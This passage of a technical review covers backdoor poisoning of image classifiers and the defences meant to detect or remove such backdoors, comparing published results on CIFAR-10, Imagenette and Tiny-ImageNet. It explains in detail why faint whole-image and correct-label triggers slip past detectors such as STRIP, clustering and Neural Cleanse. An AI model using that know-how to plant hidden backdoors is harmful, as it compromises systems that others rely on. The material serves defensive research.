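| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.463 | 0.295 |
| Imagenette | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.260 | 0.588 |

On CIFAR-10, the blended picture was almost as easy to separate as the patch at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The blended picture's score of 0.473 means that a typical image was about half as far from its own group as from the other. At 0.3 percent, both triggers were harder to separate. K-means may also split the 5,000 clean images in two at that rate instead of isolating the 150 poisoned ones, because it favours groups of similar size.

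The separation depends on the network as well as the trigger. On CIFAR-10 at 5 percent, the blend scored 0.524 and the patch 0.515 with VGG16, an older convolutional network. With a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of square tiles, the blend scored 0.433 and the patch 0.263.

Imagenette is the exception among the datasets. With 5 percent of the training images poisoned, the blend worked on 98.9 percent of test images, yet its silhouette score was only 0.022. Taken alone, this would mean that a backdoor can work almost perfectly while barely separating the poisoned images from the clean ones.

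A second measurement by Tajalli and colleagues makes that reading doubtful. They measured how far triggered test images shift along the directions that a network uses to tell classes apart. The blend on Imagenette scored 1.60 and the patch 1.78, while an attack that had failed almost completely scored 0.04. So the blend shifted the features of test images nearly as much as the patch. The silhouette score comes from training images, whose features were flattened to two dimensions with t-SNE, a plotting method that does not preserve distances. Either difference could hide a separation that exists in the full set of features.

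Optimised noise with correct labels shows the same contrast between training and test images. With 0.3 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Narcissus had a silhouette score of −0.007, so its poisoned training images did not stand out from other images of the class. It scored 1.90 on the measure for test images, close to the patch's 2.01 at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. This fits the argument about amplification, although the noise was also three times as strong in the test images.

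### Superimposing other images

STRIP, published in 2019, can check a single picture as it arrives at the classifier. It superimposes a number of clean images on the picture, one at a time, and has the network classify each mixture. An ordinary photograph of a truck becomes hard to recognise with a frog or a ship on top, so the predictions vary. If the picture carries a trigger that survives the mixing, the network keeps predicting the target class. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy of the predictions,

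−Σ q_k log₂ q_k

where q_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. With ten classes, entropy runs from zero, when the network is certain, to about 3.3 bits, when it finds all classes equally likely. STRIP flags pictures with low average entropy.

The method assumes that the trigger remains effective when another image covers it. A patch with a contrast of 200 levels still has 100 after mixing in equal parts. A blended trigger starts out much fainter. If the picture is 0.2k + 0.8x and the clean image is c, the equal mixture is

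0.1k + 0.4x + 0.5c

so superimposing halves the blend ratio. Whether the trigger survives depends on how well the network responds at half strength, and the face-recognition results of Chen and colleagues give some idea of this. After training with 1,154 faces, a cartoon learned at α = 0.05 worked on 99.99 percent of faces at 0.2 and still on 94.19 percent at 0.1. Random noise learned at 0.2 fell from 93.15 to 14.17 percent. STRIP should therefore catch that cartoon easily and often miss the noise. The comparison is not exact, because a mixture of two photographs gives the network weaker evidence for any other class than a single clear face does.

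Mixing also halves the amplitude of an added sinusoid, from Δ = 20 to Δ = 10. When the poisoned training images had correct labels, the network often changed its prediction only if the stripes were stronger than those in training, so half-strength stripes should rarely keep the prediction at the target class. An attacker who strengthens the trigger at test time makes the backdoor more reliable but also easier for STRIP to detect, because more of the trigger remains after mixing.

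Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, go further, stating that STRIP's assumption does not hold for many attacks whose triggers are not confined to one spot. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that the assumption holds for a whole-image trigger the network has learned well but fails for one it has barely learned.

### The detectors compared on blends and stripes

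Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, tested these detectors on CIFAR-10 with 5 percent of the images poisoned. They report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The figures are averages over six network designs:

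| Detector | Patch, training / test | Blend, training / test | Sinusoid (SIG), training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 62.9 / 45.5 | 51.6 / 40.5 | 58.9 / 52.7 |
| Activation clustering | 77.6 / 74.6 | 76.2 / 65.9 | 84.4 / 56.9 |
| STRIP | 97.9 / 97.7 | 84.6 / 83.0 | 81.7 / 57.4 |
| Image frequencies | 92.3 / 91.6 | 80.7 / 79.4 | 63.0 / 56.5 |
| Training loss (ABL) | 85.6 / – | 88.2 / – | 97.4 / – |
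| Cognitive Distillation | 94.0 / 94.7 | 93.5 / 93.4 | 96.9 / 90.9 |

STRIP worked best on the patch, less well on the blend, and little better than guessing on test images with the sinusoid. It did much better on training images with the sinusoid. If those images had correct labels, both the stripes and the photograph were evidence for the target class, which would help keep the prediction the same when STRIP mixed in other images.

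Spectral signatures did no better than guessing on the blended trigger. Huang and colleagues explain that the method requires the target class, which they did not supply. The result is therefore a fair estimate of how the method performs for a defender who scores the whole dataset at once, but not for one who has already identified the suspicious class.

The detector based on image frequencies checks the picture for unnatural fine detail and does not use the victim's network. It did badly on the sinusoid, even though a sinusoid is a single pure frequency. Six waves across 32 columns is a fairly coarse pattern, which a detector of fine detail could easily miss. ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning) flags images with unusually low training loss, because networks tend to learn a trigger faster than ordinary content. It was the best of all the detectors on the sinusoid, but it only works during training.

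A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many poisoned images at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width, STRIP's AUROC of 84.6 percent on blended training images corresponds to a detection rate of about 42 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, compared with about 89 percent for the patch. In a training set with 2,500 blended images, STRIP would miss around 1,450, nearly ten times the 150 that were enough for a blend to work on 94.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images, so removing the flagged images and retraining would probably not remove the backdoor.

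Huang and colleagues' own method, Cognitive Distillation, searches each image for the smallest part that still gives the same network output when random noise replaces everything else. This part is large and covers the main object in a clean photograph, but it was small in images with a trigger, even when the trigger filled the frame. The detector therefore flags images where this part is small. By the same bell-curve calculation, it would catch about 69 percent of the blended training images at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

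Huang and colleagues also trained new networks on images that kept only the part of each trigger the search had selected, about 40 percent of the image area, with the original pixels restored elsewhere. When they tested these networks with the full triggers, the attacks were almost as successful as before or equally so, and the sinusoid was slightly more effective. A network can thus learn a backdoor from less than half of a whole-image trigger, as one might expect from the linear model for patterns that lie partly along directions where images vary little.

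### A defence that looks for pixels that vary too little

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, developed a method that also recovers part of the trigger. It requires no images known to be clean. The defender:

1. trains a very simple network, with only one or two convolutional layers, which can memorise a trigger but classifies ordinary photographs badly;
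2. takes the 20 images in each class that this network classifies most confidently, as probable carriers of the trigger;
3. finds the pixel that most influences the prediction on those images, and treats the class as suspicious if the pixel matters much less on the images classified least confidently;
4. keeps the pixels that both influence the prediction strongly and vary little among the 20 images, and uses their average values as an estimate of the trigger;
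5. adds the estimated trigger to images from other classes and discards it if the network does not move them to the suspicious class;
6. trains a small detector on images with and without the estimated trigger, at random blend ratios from 0.1 to 1, and uses it to search the dataset.

Pixel variance across images can help detect a fixed trigger, because the trigger makes the images more alike. Blending the trigger in at opacity α multiplies the variance of each pixel it covers by (1 − α)². At α = 0.2 the factor is 0.64, so the variance under a small blended patch falls by about a third, while the variance around the patch does not change.

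A whole-image blend removes this contrast. It multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere, and the method cancels that factor exactly when it rescales the variances to run from 0 to 1. An added signal changes the variance only through clipping. The fourth step can therefore locate a blended patch, but for a uniform whole-image trigger it can use only the pixels' influence. Aseervatham and colleagues do assume that triggers are small and simple.

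They tested six triggers with 10 percent of the training set poisoned. Four were three-by-three squares and grids, one was a small Hello Kitty, and one was a Hello Kitty that spans the whole image. They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that really are poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. The table compares the average F1 over all six triggers, in percent, with that of three other methods. AGPD and SCAn had ten clean images per class. SCAn looks for two clusters in the features of each class.

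| Dataset | Blend ratio | Variance-based | ABL | AGPD | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 93.3 | 68.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 96.9 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 98.7 | 84.4 | 90.7 | 99.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.1 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.2 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 79.5 | 92.3 |

Aseervatham and colleagues do not give detection and false-alarm rates, but the F1 score limits the possible values. If 10 percent of the images are poisoned, a detector with an F1 of 93.3 percent could, at one extreme, miss about 12 percent of the poisoned images and raise no false alarms. At the other extreme, it could catch every poisoned image and flag 1.6 percent of the clean ones.

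These averages are weak evidence about whole-image blends, because only one of the six triggers, a large cartoon, spans the image. On CIFAR-10, the method's F1 on the cartoon was at least about 60 percent at a blend ratio of 0.1 and 81 percent at 0.2. These minimums assume that it scored 100 percent on the other five triggers. On Tiny-ImageNet at 0.1, it could have failed completely on the cartoon. Aseervatham and colleagues give separate results for the cartoon only at full opacity, where the new method scored above 99.8 percent on both datasets. AGPD scored 79 percent on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny-ImageNet, which they attribute to the size of the pattern.

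The 10 percent poisoning rate also made detection easier, because the tests moved relabelled images from all the other classes into the target class. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the target class is then poisoned. On Tiny-ImageNet, the target class grows to more than 10,000 images while every other class has about 450, so counting the labels would expose the attack. An attacker who needs to poison only 0.3 percent of the training set leaves far fewer altered images to find.

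Detection became much harder when every class was the target of its own trigger. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the variance-based method scored 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 9 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, and SCAn failed completely on both. Those tests used only the small squares and grids.

### Making the poisoned images stand out

Qi and colleagues criticize most of these detectors for relying on the hope that poisoned images will look different inside a normally trained network. The difference may be small when few images carry the trigger, and it varies between datasets, as the Imagenette scores also suggest. Attackers can also design attacks that suppress the separation in feature space.

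They argue that the defender controls the training and can therefore force a difference to appear. In confusion training, the defender trains a network on the suspect data together with a small set of images known to be clean, but gives these known clean images random labels and a large weight in the loss. A truck in this set may be labeled "frog" in one batch and "ship" in another. The network can no longer associate the shape of a truck with the label "truck", and it misclassifies most clean images in the suspect data.

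The network still associates the trigger with the target class, because none of the randomly labelled images carries the trigger. It therefore still fits most of the poisoned images. The defender flags the images whose given labels the network still predicts.

For a whole-image trigger, this approach has an advantage over STRIP and clustering because it needs only a trigger that the network can learn, which an attacker cannot give up without losing the backdoor. STRIP also needs the trigger to survive superimposing, and clustering needs the poisoned images to form a compact group. The approach should also help when the poisoned images are correctly labeled, since it removes the ordinary content that let the network ignore the trigger. However, a trigger that appears in very few images may still be too weak to learn.

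Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 14 attacks on three image datasets and one malware dataset, and report that it did better than 14 other defences. On CIFAR-10 it needed between 250 and 2,000 clean images. They suggest using a small network to clean the dataset and then training any larger model on the result. The method needs the training data, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded only a finished model.

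## Detecting the backdoor in a trained model

Someone who downloads a trained classifier has its weights and usually some clean images, but not the training set or the trigger. They can search for a change to the input that makes the classifier assign every image to one class, or look inside the network for the parts that produce the backdoor behavior.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, describe it as an optimisation. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a picture r that minimise

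L(f((1 − m)x + mr), t) + λ Σm

on average over a few clean images x. Here f is the network and L is the loss. The mask holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its own value, and at 1 it takes the value from r. The second term adds up the mask, so larger masks cost more. The weight λ starts small, so that the search first finds a mask that works, and then rises to shrink that mask.

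The defender repeats this for every class and compares the mask sizes, Σm. Making a network call every image a bird normally takes a large change, such as pasting a bird over the middle of the picture. If the network has a patch backdoor for "bird", a few pixels are enough, and the mask for that class is far smaller than the others.

The altered image, (1 − m)x + mr, is the blending formula with a separate blend ratio for each pixel. The search can therefore represent a blended trigger exactly, but the trigger's size, measured as Σm, is large. A patch of three by three pixels has a size of 9. A cartoon blended at α = 0.2 over 32 by 32 pixels has a size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, which is about the same as an opaque square 14 pixels wide. Added signals are smaller than the cartoon by this measure. On a mid-grey image, a mask that reproduces the sinusoid with Δ = 20 has a size of about 101,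 and a mask for noise of 8 levels has a size of about 64.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Matters*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with patches of increasing size and 5 percent of the training set poisoned. It detected squares 4, 7 and 10 pixels wide but missed those of 13 pixels and more. A 13-pixel square has a size of 169, so if only size matters, the method should miss a blend at α = 0.2. The sinusoid is about the size of the largest square it detected. (The search might also find a smaller mask that uses only part of the pattern.)

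A blended trigger doesn't produce a suspiciously large mask either. The search looks for the smallest change that works, so if an ordinary class needs a mask of size 150, the mask for a target class will also be about 150, even if its trigger has a size of 205.

Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on several kinds of backdoor, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each. It correctly classified 88 percent of the networks when the trigger was a patch that works on any image. Its accuracy was 55 and 45 percent for two photo filters that recolour the whole picture, and 65 percent for warping. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 40 networks, chance often moves the result by eight points. In the warping case, the reconstructed trigger was so large that the method could not distinguish it from natural features of the target class.

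Triggers that cover only part of the image can also defeat the method. Its accuracy was 53 percent for a patch that works on only one class of images. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that it missed a network with three patches, each with a different target class, because a small mask is less unusual when three of the ten masks are small.

### Searching for a small added change

A defender can search without a mask for a fixed grid of numbers v such that the network assigns x + v to class t for nearly every image x, and measure the size of v by its Euclidean length. Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show that this treats whole-image triggers and patches much more equally. The sums and lengths use brightness values from 0 to 1.

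| Trigger | Sum of all changes | Euclidean length | Largest change (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | 207 |
| Blended picture | 230 | 4.92 | 49 |
| Optimised noise (Grond) | 87.6 | 1.62 | 9 |

The blend is 17 times as large as the patch by the sum, but only 1.7 times as large by Euclidean length. Grond's noise is more than six times as large as the patch by the sum, but its Euclidean length is shorter than the patch's. These are the sizes of the real triggers, and a search might find shorter ones.

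Adding the same grid of pixel values to every image cannot reproduce a blend exactly, because blending also fades each photograph towards the average image x̄. The rest of the change, α(k − x̄), is the same for every image, and a search for an added pattern can find it. Only this part contains the key picture k, so it probably causes most of the backdoor's effect.

A more serious difficulty is that added patterns known as universal adversarial perturbations also work on clean networks, so the search will find a fairly short v for many classes. The target class stands out only if its v is much shorter. The traffic-sign experiments by Liao and colleagues suggest that it can be, since poisoning let their optimised mask work at about a quarter of the strength it needed without poisoning.

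Each of those backdoors made the classifier label one kind of sign as one other kind. To find one, the defender would have to search separately for each pair of source and target classes, which takes 1,806 searches for 43 kinds of sign.

### Starting from a few triggered images

BEAGLE is for a defender who also has some images containing the trigger. A user notices strange misclassifications and saves the images, and an analyst separates each one into a clean image and a trigger. Cheng and colleagues assume the defender has about ten triggered images, about 100 clean ones, and a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic images of the same kind.

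Separating the trigger from the photographs is hard when the trigger is faint and covers the whole image. Averaging ten images blended at α = 0.2 leaves the key picture at a fifth of its contrast, mixed with traces of the photographs. If pixel values vary by about 64 levels in both the key picture and the photographs, the key picture contributes about 13 levels of variation to the average and the photographs about 16. The analyst therefore cannot recover the key picture from the average alone, and also needs to know what ordinary pictures look like and how the network responds.

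BEAGLE starts with poor guesses at the clean image and the trigger and improves them in turn, since a better estimate of one improves the other. It describes the trigger either as a patch or as a transformation of the whole picture. It then groups similar triggers and builds a scanner for each group. Each scanner searches other networks for that type of backdoor and needs no triggered images.

Cheng and colleagues tested BEAGLE on 2,532 networks and ten attacks, including blended pictures and SIG. They report that its scanners reached an accuracy of 0.9 on all the attacks, while the accuracy of existing scanners fell from above 0.9 to below 0.55 on attacks they were not designed for. The recovered triggers worked on 96 percent of images, and the networks classified all of the recovered clean images correctly. For Februus, an older method, the figures were 45 and 38 percent. Februus cuts out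 the region that dominates the network's output and fills in the hole, so the comparison favours BEAGLE when the trigger covers the whole image.

A scanner built from a recovered trigger is more useful on other networks than the trigger itself. When Cheng and colleagues applied recovered triggers to new networks, they identified 80 and 83 percent of the networks correctly for the two photo filters but only 60 percent for patches, which differ in shape and colour from network to network while a filter stays the same. An attacker who blends in a different picture each time would cause the same problem. Without an incident to start from, a defender has to rely on scanners that others have built from earlier attacks.

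### Removing the channels that carry the backdoor

Each channel in a convolutional layer detects one learned pattern across the image. A channel that carries a backdoor responds to the trigger and influences the output. Researchers call this response trigger-activated change and measure it as the average difference between a channel's values with and without the trigger. A defender can remove backdoor channels by pruning, which sets their weights to zero. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure its effect and has to find these channels indirectly.

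In 2021, Wu and Wang detected backdoors with adversarial neuron pruning, which multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to maximize the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors under this disturbance than clean ones, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class even though the images carried no trigger. Wu and Wang explain that backdoor neurons are almost inactive on clean images, but the right disturbance can activate them.

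The method then learns a mask with one number from 0 to 1 for each neuron. The mask has to keep the loss low both for the network as it is and for the disturbed network, and the neurons with the lowest numbers are the ones to prune. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so a small set of clean images is enough. In their main tests, Wu and Wang used 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, varied the weights by up to 40 percent and pruned every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. The blended trigger was random noise with changed labels, and SIG was the sinusoid on 80 percent of one class. The results, in percent, were:

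| Repair | Blend, attack success | Blend, clean accuracy | SIG, attack success | SIG, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.82 | 94.26 | 93.64 |
| Further training at a high learning rate | 10.20 | 88.98 | 0.39 | 88.63 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.39 | 92.40 | 0.32 | 91.64 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 13.57 | 88.26 | 0.52 | 85.88 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.46 | 93.44 | 0.28 | 93.40 |

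Every method removed the SIG backdoor, so the blended noise is the better test. Fine-pruning removes neurons in the last convolutional layer that are inactive on clean images, then retrains the network. It left nearly two thirds of the blended-noise attack's success. Adversarial neuron pruning removed almost all of it and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

That result depends on the settings. With disturbances of only 10 percent, the same method pruned 159 neurons and the blend still worked 65.19 percent of the time. With 40 percent, a more thorough search for the worst disturbance, using ten steps instead of one, increased the number of pruned neurons from 233 to 296 but also raised attack success from 0.46 to 31.34 percent. Wu and Wang explain that too many neurons look suspicious under a strong disturbance.

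A defender could not tell from clean accuracy that the repair had failed, because it was 94.28 percent after the failed repair and 93.44 percent after the successful one. Wu and Wang recommend choosing the settings on a network with a known patch backdoor, and the settings they chose this way also worked against the blended trigger.

A method from 2025 estimates the trigger-activated change directly. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, search for an added change in the network's final features instead of in the pixels. For each class t, they find the shortest shift s for which

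(w_t − w_j) · (φ(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every clean image x and every other class j. As before, φ(x) stands for the features of the image and w_j for the weights that turn them into a score for class j. The shift therefore has to give class t at least as high a score as any other class on every image. For each rival class only the most resistant image matters, so with 500 images and ten classes, 4,500 conditions reduce to nine. That makes the calculation fast, but a few unusual images can determine the length of the shift.

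The defender suspects the class with an unusually short shift, then continues training the network to classify clean images correctly even when that shift is added to their features. The method does not depend on how much of the image the trigger covers, so it should suit whole-image triggers. Iwahana and colleagues report that it removes backdoors more reliably than existing methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet.

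Iwahana and colleagues give two reasons why the target class should have a short shift. The first is that triggers change images only slightly, so the features should also change only slightly. This is doubtful, because a network has to amplify a faint trigger before it can outweigh the image's real content. The second, more convincing reason is that backdoor training moves the boundary of the target class towards the clean images of other classes. They also compared the estimated shift with the real trigger-activated change on CIFAR-10 and found that the two were strongly correlated.

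### What the channel measurements leave out

Tajalli and colleagues measured both properties of a backdoor channel. For influence, they used an upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input, which depends only on the weights. Their joint measure, TUP, is calculated for each channel as

TUP = (trigger's effect in the backdoored network / trigger's effect in a clean network) × influence limit

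They average the effects over a set of images, and then average TUP over all channels of the last convolutional layer. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent where the attack uses poisoning, were:

| Network | Highest influence limit | Largest trigger effect | Average TUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | – | – |
| Patch | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| Blended picture | 6.49 | 3.05 | 3.68 |
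| Narcissus | 7.37 | 6.23 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

The difference between the blend's 3.68 and the patch's 16.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. When Tajalli and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, TUP typically varied by about 7 percent, and the order of the four attacks they retrained, ranked by TUP, never changed. The blend worked on 99.8 percent of images, so it was not a weaker backdoor.

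The blend's low value may come largely from dividing by the effect on a clean network. The largest effects in the backdoored networks were similar, at 3.05 and 3.90, and so were the influence limits. But a picture blended over every pixel probably also has a large effect on a clean network, which makes the ratio small. Across all the configurations, TUP tended to be lower for triggers that changed the image more in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.80 to −0.47 for the rank correlation. The division could produce at least part of this correlation by itself, though Tajalli and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off between hiding in the image and hiding in the network.

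Averaging over channels can also hide a backdoor. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels. If 511 of them had a TUP of 2 and one had a TUP of 1,000, the average would be about 4, close to the blend's value. DFBA, an attack that writes its backdoor into one channel per layer of an already trained network, comes close to this case. Its largest trigger effect was more than 100 times the patch's, but its average TUP was lower than the patch's. A measure that covers only the last layer could also miss a backdoor that relies mainly on an earlier one.

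No value of TUP counts as safe. In a network without a backdoor, the ratio should be about 1, so TUP would roughly equal the average influence limit, not zero. Tajalli and colleagues do not publish that figure for a clean network, so it is unclear how far 3.68 is above it.

The defender in this section could not calculate TUP, because it requires the trigger and a clean network trained on the same data. The influence limit can be calculated from the weights alone, but it does not reveal the blended trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent, its highest value was 5.76, compared with 6.09 for the clean network. That difference is smaller than the roughly 17 percent by which retraining alone typically changes the limit. The network attacked with Grond, in which the attacker adjusts the weights during training, had a limit of 3.60, so a defender who looks for high values would rate it safer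 than the clean one.

### Ten defences on the same attacks

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences against the attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three of them, including Neural Cleanse, reconstruct triggers, four look for poisoned samples, and three repair the network. They recorded how often the attack still worked after a repair and how accurate the detectors were.

They then asked whether attacks with small traces were harder to defend against. They adjusted for the dataset and for each attack's original success rate, since an attack that hardly worked to begin with can look easy to remove. After this adjustment, the results of each type of defence were most closely associated with the traces it uses. Trigger reconstruction was associated with the size of the change to the image, sample detection with the separation of the features, and repair with the measurements of channels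 and weights. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences.

When an attack survives Neural Cleanse, a defender learns little about whether it would survive pruning. Tajalli and colleagues treat a successful defence as proof that an attack left a usable trace, but they do not conclude from a failed defence that the attack left none.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Most repairs count as successful when the original trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) challenges this standard, arguing that a backdoored network maps many pixel patterns to the same region of its feature space, so a repair can disable the known pattern without stopping other patterns from reaching that region.

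The argument assumes that a trigger changes the image only slightly but nearly always produces the target class. It also assumes robustness, meaning that under most small changes a triggered image keeps the target class and a clean image keeps its correct class. Robustness to every small change would contradict the first assumption, because the trigger is itself a small change that moves a clean image to another class.

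A cartoon blended at α = 0.2 satisfies the first premise only loosely. It changes a pixel by up to 51 levels, and the paper reports an SSIM of 0.495 for this trigger on CIFAR-10, well below the score of 1 for identical images. The paper doesn't specify which distance measure to use for robustness, and a change can be small by one measure and large by another.

The second premise is easier to accept. In the linear model used earlier, the blended trigger that Tajalli and colleagues measured can raise the detector's score by about 1,250, while random noise of the same length typically moves it by about 23. Unlike the trigger, then, almost all changes of that length are harmless to a clean image.

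Robustness implies that patterns close to the trigger also work, such as the same cartoon at α = 0.19. For patterns that look different, the paper relies on networks compressing their input. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, which the networks in the paper reduce to 512 features. If the features were a linear function of the pixels, an image could be changed in at least 2,560 independent ways without changing its features, and adding any of these changes to the trigger would give a new trigger. This supports the claim that alternative triggers exist, but it does not show that poisoning created them, because clean networks compress images in the same way.

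To find alternatives in practice, the paper subtracts the average features of clean images from those of triggered ones, which gives a backdoor direction. It then adjusts the pixels of each test image step by step to raise the score of the target class and move the features along that direction. These are its results for the blended cartoon on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, in percent:

| Network | Success of the original trigger | Success of the alternative triggers |
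|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 83.98 | 99.53 |
| After BAN | 9.44 | 87.48 |
| After NAD | 7.86 | 79.11 |

BAN, from 2024, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, much like adversarial neuron pruning. NAD trains the network to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean teacher network. In this test, the teacher had learned from the whole unpoisoned dataset, and a defender with such a teacher could use it instead. In the same paper, retraining on triggered images with correct labels reduced the original trigger's success to about the level of guessing, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

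These results show that the repaired networks are still easy to fool, but they do not show that the backdoor survives. The alternative triggers are computed separately for each image, so they have the same form as ordinary adversarial examples, which also fool clean networks. The paper reports that the original trigger has a success rate close to chance on clean networks, but it does not report how the image-by-image attack performs on them. If that attack also sent about 87 percent of images to the target class on a clean network, the result after BAN would not be evidence that the backdoor survived.

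The paper responds that its alternatives move the features along the backdoor direction. But moving along that direction strongly raises the target class's score, so any successful attack towards that class is likely to move the features partly the same way, whether or not a backdoor exists. Even a standard attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded on 96.99 percent of images on the blended network, with changes of at most 8 levels.

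In the linear model, changes of 8 levels can supply at most 443 of the blended trigger's 1,250, or about a third. The attack's high success rate could mean that the network responds to a third of its trigger, or that the attack does not use the backdoor at all. In another of the paper's experiments, the attack could aim for any wrong class, and the networks predicted the target class less often than most others. This also suggests that the target class is not especially close to ordinary images.

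A stronger test would use a single fixed pattern that differs from the cartoon and works on many images. The paper leaves this to future work. If such a pattern worked on the repaired network but not on a clean network with the same design and training, that would be good evidence that the repair had left the backdoor in place.
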